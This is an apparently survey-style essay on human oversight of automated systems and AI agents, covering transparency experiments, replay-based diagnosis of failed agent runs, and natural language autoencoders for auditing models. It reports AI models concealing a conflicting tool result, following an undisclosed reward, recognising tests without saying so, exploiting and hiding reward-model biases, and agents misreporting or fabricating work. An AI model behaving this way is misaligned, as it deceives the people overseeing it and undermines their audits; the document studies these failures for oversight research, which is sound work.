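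The recommendation itself may be the problem, since it gives people an answer before they have looked at the evidence. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) by showing the extra information with and without a recommendation. With a recommendation, participants chose the right drone more often but were worse at telling whether the displayed information was accurate. This fits the idea that a recommendation discourages scrutiny. However, the extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, so removing the recommendation would have made their choices less accurate.

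### Ships, cockpits and control rooms

Most of these participants were students with about an hour of training, and experts might use the same information better. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft mention nautical navigation as one field where experts have benefited. In the experiment they cite, 34 navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They saw sixteen traffic situations on four displays that revealed different amounts about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload. Their task was only to interpret what the system showed, so the experiment did not measure whether transparency helped them catch its mistakes. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also see the experiment as a warning about using transparency when decisions are urgent.

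Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied a simpler ship task with students. An aid recommended which way to turn to avoid another vessel, and was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was needed. In an earlier version of the task, participants had followed only 71% of its recommendations. They usually followed recommendations to turn right and pass behind the other ship, as the collision rules require, but often refused to turn left. For the new experiment, the researchers made the aid take the collision rules into account and told the 72 participants so in advance. People then followed the advice more often and kept a safer distance. Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation, but they had also changed the aid, and they compared the results with those of a different experiment. Participants may simply have preferred an aid that respected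 the rules they had just learned.

In a second experiment with a cleaner comparison, half the participants also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, and this made no difference to their performance. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found a similar result in their drone experiment. Participants rejected 74% of wrong advice when the aid was "somewhat confident" and 64% when it was "highly confident", so they used the ratings. But they also rejected more of the correct advice when confidence was low, and overall they did no better than people without the ratings.

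The clearest negative result comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: keeping a moving circle on a target, responding to warning lights, following radio instructions and managing fuel. When a model of their workload indicated that they had too much to do, the automation took over a task or offered to. The study compared a transparent display, which showed the automation's state and reasons, with an opaque one that showed much less.

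Transparency increased the aviators' workload, and they understood and anticipated the situation better with the opaque display. Vogl and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but explanations take attention, and these aviators had little to spare. The best combination was an opaque display with automation that waited for the aviator's consent. The researchers recommend this as the default, with explanations available on demand or at selected moments. However, the drone experiments suggest that people often don't ask for on-demand explanations.

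Van de Merwe and colleagues review three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operators in nuclear control rooms. In the first two, the interface showed the automation's activity beside the pumps, valves and other components concerned, along with some separate displays and spoken messages. With this component-level information, operators reported a lower workload, responded faster to disturbances and detected more process deviations. In the third, one automatic system ran the whole plant, and separate displays listed its current steps, past actions and alerts. Operators got no clear benefit from these displays, and they detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks of their own.

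The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Information beside a valve helps an operator who is already looking at the valve, whereas a separate screen about the automation competes with the plant for attention. But the third experiment also changed the operators' job from running the plant with automated help to watching a machine run it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of the new job.

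### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues examined 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, mainly when people responded to proposals or supervised a system they could control. The benefits were less clear when people only watched. In Boyce and colleagues' test, for example, 45 students watched a simulated ground robot and answered questions about it, and those who also saw its reasons or forecasts did not show better situation awareness.

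Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combined results statistically and were more positive. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis found a large average improvement in accuracy, a medium one in speed, and greater dependence on the automation. Rajabiyazdi, however, concluded in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that ten comparable experiments did not justify the claim that transparency improves task performance on average.

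These results conflict less than they seem to. The reviews cover different sets of experiments. In the talk slides *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments but, to avoid combining unlike things, analyzed each kind of comparison separately, such as a display with one added type of information against the same display without it. Ten varied experiments may be too few to detect a real average benefit, so this result doesn't show that there is none. A larger collection, however, can produce a precise average of displays that have little in common. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and advance instructions about an algorithm as forms of transparency, although the experiments above suggest that these work differently. Rajabiyazdi had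 also not yet assessed publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. If an aid is right with probability r, people accept a share H of its correct advice, and they reject a share R of its wrong advice, then

overall accuracy = r × H + (1 − r) × R.

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a new display raises H from 85% to 91% but lowers R from 72% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises from 83.7% to 87.9%, but people miss 40% of the aid's mistakes instead of 28%. In an average over many experiments, this will count as a success for transparency. As the aid becomes more reliable, the average depends more on people agreeing with the aid and reveals less about oversight.

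Experiments also differ in how much information they show and how much other work the operator has. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five early studies and found that showing a system's reasons generally improved performance, but that adding more information sometimes reduced it. The drone participants had one task and a display made largely of bars and symbols, while Vogl and colleagues' aviators had four tasks, so extra information probably affected the two groups differently.

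### Understanding, trusting and catching mistakes

Experiments give different amounts of support to the claims that transparency improves understanding, increases trust and helps people detect mistakes, though researchers often present these effects as parts of a single benefit.

There is reasonably good evidence that transparency improves people's understanding, though not every study found this. Nine of the 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. The study of navigators had a positive result and the study of army aviators a negative one. Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. Researchers commonly either pause the task to ask factual questions or have people rate their own awareness. In one experiment that used both methods, transparency improved the answers to the factual questions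 but not the ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may measure confidence instead, which would make them a poor test of whether an interface informs people or only reassures them.

Transparency affects trust less consistently. Trust rose with transparency in the 2024 drone experiment, but not in the one that varied the aid's reliability or among the aviators, whose trust depended mainly on whether the automation asked before taking over. More trust isn't necessarily good. In the 2024 experiment, a better display raised people's trust in the aid even though the aid's reliability stayed at 75%. Trust also doesn't predict behaviour very well. Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between how much people said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it, and they cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more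 were not reliably more dependent on it.

The evidence that transparency helps is weakest for catching a system's mistakes, which matters most for oversight. In the pooled results of the six drone experiments, people accepted more good advice but caught no more of the bad. In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, however, people defending a military base with several drones accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when they saw more of the system's reasoning. Skraaning and Jamieson's operators also detected more process deviations with component-level displays, although a deviation in the plant is not the same as a mistake by the automation.

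Even these detection rates may be too optimistic for real systems. Researchers need enough mistakes to measure how often people catch them, so the aid gave wrong advice on 25% of missions in the 2024 drone experiment, and on 20% when students could choose the detailed display. Participants also learned after each mission whether the aid had been right. Operators have far less reason to keep comparing a system's explanations with the facts if it fails once in a thousand decisions and they may not hear about the failure until much later.

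## Diagnosis: finding the step where a run went wrong

In the drone experiments, participants could accept or reject one recommendation per mission. An AI agent, by contrast, may take fifty or a hundred steps before it delivers a result, and its user can usually check only the trace, which records its plan, steps, tool calls and stated reasons. If the result is wrong, the mistake could be anywhere in the trace, or it could be something the agent failed to do, which the trace won't contain.

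Diagnosis means finding the step or cause that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. This takes more than noticing that something is wrong. The Remote Agent team noticed around seven in the morning that the engine was still running, but did not find the missing safeguard until late afternoon. Diagnosis also takes more than an explanation that fits the record. A reader can usually find a step in a failed run that looks careless, but successful runs contain careless steps too, so that step may not have caused the failure.

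### What makes a step decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this step formally. A step in a failed run is decisive if replacing its action with a correct one would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps following from the change. If several steps qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and pays out the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could have saved the run. Under the "earliest" rule, the decisive step is step 5, which a designer needs to know about to prevent the next failure. A manager who only wants this customer to get the right refund can correct the amount at step 40. A misspelt search that the agent noticed and repeated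 correctly is not decisive, even if it looks bad.

The definition doesn't specify which agent continues after the correction. Zhang and colleagues describe the later actions as "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", as if an agent that makes no mistakes took over. The original agent might read the policy at step 5 and still misapply it at step 40. If the same agent continues, a correction only changes the probability of success, and measuring that change takes several attempts.

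Some failures have no decisive step. If an agent makes two independent mistakes, correcting only one may not fix the result. The agent may also just give up. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) replayed 596 failed runs of a customer service agent to find the first database change that put the goal out of reach. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job.

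### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Microsoft Research, reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. They used the Magentic-UI interface, which shows a web-browsing agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

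For the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent along the way. These are the results that people and agent reached together, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

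In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant mistook a report of an action for a reading of the actual state, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the valve light.

Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to solving it. In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was already visible. A trace doesn't show steps the agent skipped, so a reader has to know what should have been there.

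### Three other ways to show a run

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The Specification display was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests to the museum.

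Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct on some tasks.

| Display | Right judgements when the answer was wrong | Right judgements when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
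| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best, but each display came with its own three tasks, so the checklist's tasks may just have been easier. People also took longer with it and went back to the full trace more often.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible; one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because failed runs often follow one too. Suppose half of all runs fail, and 90% of successful runs and 80% of failed runs have a reasonable-looking plan. Seeing such a plan should then raise your confidence in the result from 50% to only about 53%. In the aquarium example, the right plan was to look up the prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth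 price or made it up.

### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace, highlighted the relevant text and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with a copy of the original interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

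The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Across all answers, they took 221 seconds instead of 233. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48), with g = 0.18.

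The published averages imply that even those two extra judgements did not come from catching more errors. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came from two right answers that people rejected with the old interface and nobody rejected with the new one. In the drone experiments, people similarly accepted more good advice but caught no more of the bad advice.

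People's confidence changed more than their accuracy with the new interface. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one (g = 0.85). People who correctly accepted an answer with the old interface averaged 5.0, so lower confidence could have served as a warning to check again. With the new interface, people who correctly accepted an answer averaged 4.7, about the same as those who missed an error, so confidence could no longer serve as that warning.

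The tick marks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick for any requirement that the trace wrongly described as met. An automated version that relied on the trace would have the same weakness.

The samples are small. The confidence result rests on 11 missed errors with each interface, and its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The interval for the time saved on correctly identified errors includes zero. The accuracy interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which doesn't rule out a real improvement. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. The study therefore doesn't prove that the design fails. Designers still have good reason to measure confidence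 separately for right and wrong judgements, because people could find an interface faster and more convincing but miss as many errors as before.

### How developers check their agents

Everyday users have less time for checking than study participants do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in the summer of 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers set limits before a task, worked out a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent run, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because they split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Small tasks also make diagnosis easier, since there are fewer steps to check.

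Most of the discussion was about reviewing results, and there the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

Judging by the plan misled the Microsoft participants. Tests are a better shortcut because they check what the code does instead of how the agent describes it, but they catch only the mistakes their author thought to test for. If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest habit to defend, since the user is least able to spot a mistake there. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not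 known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Some were happy to let the agent run freely on quick prototypes. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors developers miss with each habit. But the interviews do suggest that people will often only glance at a display designed for patient reading.

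### Errors depend on what the user asked for

The definition of a decisive step assumes that someone can tell success from failure. That is easy when a program checks the answer, but the Microsoft participants often changed their minds about what they wanted. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted to handle this differently, so the same trace can contain an error for one user but not for another.

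In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define failures by what the user expected. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, found 4,367 that described such failures, and sorted them into 23 categories. Many concern how the agent worked, regardless of how good the result was. For example, one user wanted advice on a document, but the agent started rewriting it. Other agents ignored instructions, departed from an agreed plan or reported work they had not done.

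Mittal and colleagues propose interfaces that organise a run around the user's "mandate", meaning how the user expects the agent to carry out the task. Before the run, the interface would show how the agent has interpreted the request, perhaps with a rehearsal. During the run, it would group actions under the user's goals instead of listing them in order. Afterwards, it would offer evidence such as screenshots or a short video, so that the user needn't rely on the agent's report. For example, a picture of the shopping cart would have shown that an item was missing.

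This is a proposal, and the Microsoft checklist was a partial version of it. That checklist showed people the requirements but didn't help them catch more errors, so organising the display around the mandate may not be enough. The evidence about whether each requirement is met has to be independent of the agent's own account.

The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users about these failures. Participants expected the categories they considered more serious to be harder to notice. But they were giving opinions about written scenarios, and the survey didn't test whether they could detect the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. That may be partly because people who overlooked a failure couldn't report having experienced it.

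### The trouble with labelling finished traces

Since people find traces slow to read, researchers have tried having language models read them instead. To test the models, they need failures with known causes. In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures by reading the logs. This took 84 hours, nearly half an hour per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method in the study identified the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. Later systems have reached 52% on one part of the data.

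However, high scores can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always picks the last step. On sets of failures where most agents had given up, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. Such failures have no decisive step, so by convention they are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. On failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay, the rule did little better than chance.

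Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to such labels more generally because a reader of a finished transcript can't separate what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent's situation at the step in question, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly reruns a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, although its validation used synthetic cases with known causes.

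A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed script. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers saved that position too, the differences disappeared. The differences had not changed the final grades, so it is unclear how much they matter when only success or failure counts.

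### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis use replay to score diagnoses in their benchmark, ReplayRCA. The setting is the simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock. Chance plays no part in how the office responds, and before each test the software repeats the recorded actions and confirms that every response is identical. The procedure is as follows:

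1. An agent fails a task, according to a program that compares the final records with the correct ones.
2. A second model reads the whole trace. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it names one step and one replacement action.
3. The software restores the office to its state just before that step.
4. It carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue alone. It does this five times.
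5. It restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action, again with five continuations. This is the placebo.
6. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo, in percentage points.

The second model can't slip the agent any advice, because the software discards or shortens free text in the replacement.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds correctly but sent an inadequate email at step 43. Two of the models proposed a different email, after which the agent succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts. With the original email it succeeded in 1 of 5. The score is

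100 × (4/5 − 1/5) = 60 points.

Another model attributed the failure to the refund at step 42 and raised it from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed all five attempts with the new amount but succeeded in three of five when the software repeated the original refund, so the diagnosis scored −60. A reader without the correct records might have found either explanation convincing.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by luck. When the software restarted runs at a random step without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would get credit for those successes.

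Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. Scores ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points, with Grok 4.7 scoring highest. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

When GPT-6.1 Sol had to change the final step every time, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Agreement with others about where the mistake occurred was an imperfect guide to how well a model repaired runs. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked only eighth at repair.

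### Explaining a failure and preventing it

ReplayRCA also has a live version, in which a supervising model follows a run without knowing how it will end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor can let it go ahead or replace it. It can replace only one action per run, and it loses 5 points for doing so, so a replacement worth 60 points in the example above would score 55. The researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures to see whether supervisors interrupted good work.

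On the same failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs were worth much less when it supervised the run live (30.6 points) than when it read the complete trace afterwards (45.2 points). These scores don't include the penalty for interruptions. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-6.1 Sol detected which runs needed correcting but often didn't choose the right moment or action. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and only three successful ones. But it often intervened early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make its mistake later. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it named when diagnosing the same run afterwards.

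Canale and Soulis acknowledge several limits to their results. They used one simulated office, where a program can check refunds to the cent. The agents were small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, they found only three that recurred, and none was stable enough to use. The supervisors were also models, so the results can't show how well a human operator would do or which display would help. A high score doesn't necessarily identify the original cause either, since correcting the refund at step 40 can score as well as reading the policy at step 5.

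### Letting users test their own explanations

Several of the Microsoft participants wished they could return to a faulty step, change it and continue from there. AGDebugger, a tool described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), lets users reset a run to an earlier message and edit it. The paper's study tested diagnosis and repair separately. Six people looked for errors in two failed runs, and eight others received a list of the errors and tried to steer the agents to the right output.

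A run may also go wrong because of something other than the agent's decisions. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a debugger for software agents and a study in which 12 students and doctoral candidates examined agents' runs and looked for bugs. In one task, a bug in the program around the model prevented the agent from applying its changes to the code. Replacing one of the agent's decisions would not fix that bug, and a user who saw only the agent's reasoning might misidentify the cause.

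Editing a step and running the agent again is a better test than rereading the trace, but one success proves little. If more than a quarter of random restarts succeed without any correction, a user who changes one message and gets a good result may have been lucky. Running the agent a few more times, with and without the change, would help show whether the change made the difference. This is easy for code in a test environment, but a real refund or a sent email can't be undone for another try.

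## Reading a model's internal state

A trace contains only what an AI agent wrote or did with its tools. Replaying a step can show that a different action would have prevented the failure, but not why the agent chose the action it did. Some researchers examine the model's internal state to find out why.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where reading a model's internal state seemed worthwhile. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, a user asked for a simple sum and told the model to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have wrongly concluded that the tool had confirmed the answer.

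### Faithful and unfaithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still be fluent and sensible, and everything in it may be true. For example, someone who turns down a job because of the pay might say that the commute is too long, which may be true but isn't why they turned it down.

One way to expose an unfaithful explanation is to change a factor it leaves out and see whether the decision changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line to the developer's instructions that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In this setting, any explanation of the model's choice that omits the reward is unfaithful, though the effect was fragile and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's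 public service.

A second model's explanation of the first can also be unreliable. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* that language models explaining the decisions of an electricity-grid program could be fluent but wrong, and nothing in the set-up checked their explanations.

### Activations and the tools for reading them

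A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation, which carries information forward to later layers. Researchers with access to the model can record all these numbers, but the numbers mean nothing to a reader without further analysis. Three kinds of tool are common:

- A probe is a simple classifier that answers one question about an activation, such as whether the current step needs a tool. Researchers train it on activations for which they know the answer. As jaisood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, points out, someone has to choose the question in advance.
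- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of "features" from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.
- Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to a particular output. The simplest version uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if that part changed slightly.

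Probes and sparse autoencoders show what information an activation contains, but the model may not use that information. Attribution is closer to a faithful explanation because it concerns what affects the output.

### How natural language autoencoders work

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary English, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It uses two modified copies of the model under study. Training works as follows:

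1. The original model reads some text, and the software records its activation at one token and one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. The software measures the distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and it rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

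If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

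An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses before the main training began. This taught the verbalizer to write readable English, but also gave it a model's assumptions about what descriptions should contain. The main objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true.

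### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with the responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched it. This is a strong case for the method because the NLA descriptions led the researchers to a cause they could confirm independently.

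For the rigged sum, the descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's, and attribution supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised a test as a test, since a model that does so may behave differently in real use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates:

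| Material | Responses flagged |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Conversations with real users who had opted in | under 1% |

In its responses to the destructive-actions test, the model never mentioned being tested. The flagged share exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

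Nobody can check these rates directly, because there is no independent record of what the model recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rates moved in the right direction. The rates fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. They rose when the model's internal state was pushed towards recognising a test, and fell when it was pushed away. The rates still aren't probabilities, because they depend on an arbitrary rule that flags a response if any one of 50 readings is positive. If each reading were wrong once in a thousand times, this rule would flag about 5% of ordinary responses by mistake.

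In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA also detected the model's suspicion less often than the model wrote that it suspected a test. The small sample, fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, may explain some of the misses, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark used a version of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, that researchers had trained to misbehave. They gave it documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly scored such recipes higher.

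The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for reading the model's internals.

This is an improvement on a hard task, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. When it could search the documents that contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits. The researchers had trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a relevant feature. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in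 advance which layer to read.

### Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reconstruction score compares lists of numbers and does not check the description's claims, so a description could identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a nickname can identify a person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

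Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the objection by sabotaging an NLA's starting point. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, varying only the initial guesses. One NLA started from Claude's normal guesses, and another from guesses Claude wrote after being told to make every statement false. After the main training, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the sabotaged one 0.68, although 99.3% of the sabotaged NLA's claims did not fit the text. Even in the normal NLA, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, while its reconstructions improved.

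Zhang and Turner suggest that a little true information may be enough for reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA that began with only the part of each guess about the last word still reached 0.67. When Claude ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 rounds. So training can remove text that doesn't help reconstruction, but it doesn't generally select for true statements.

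The Opus 4.6 NLA was more accurate than these small ones. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than the sabotaged NLA's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLA descriptions contain fabricated claims. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and confirming important findings by another method. Their best response to this problem comes from experiments in which they edited the descriptions. In the odd-number test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised", rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. In a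 similar experiment with a rhyming poem, the edit worked about half the time. These results suggest that some descriptions capture information that influences the model, but they don't show that each claim is accurate.

Readers can check the verbalizer's claims about the text against the text itself, but its claims about the model's reasoning remain hard to verify because there is usually nothing to compare them with. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

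### Checks against known answers

Some researchers have therefore tested NLAs in cases where they already know what the model contains. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The NLAs couldn't have copied the word from the text, because it wasn't there, but they might have inferred it from the hints. Someone who reads the descriptions at many positions has a fair chance of seeing the word, but a single description usually won't include it.

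Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran several such checks on another small model, Qwen3-8B. In one, they gave the model office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it made up a result. The descriptions sometimes revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records", and only about 1% of readings from honest transcripts were false alarms.

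In another check, Qwen3-8B guessed facts about writers, such as their native language, better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the writers' essays. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the essays alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) similarly found that earlier methods of describing activations could do well on benchmarks without access to the model's internals. An operator may therefore learn more from a strong model that reads the transcript than from descriptions of a weaker model's activations. Even a correct description could be a lucky guess, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes a claim that is true of an activation from one that is also grounded in it.

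Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal how a model solves a mathematics problem when it has to answer immediately, using a test similar to one by Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt. Scores rose early in training and then declined, although the reconstructions kept improving.

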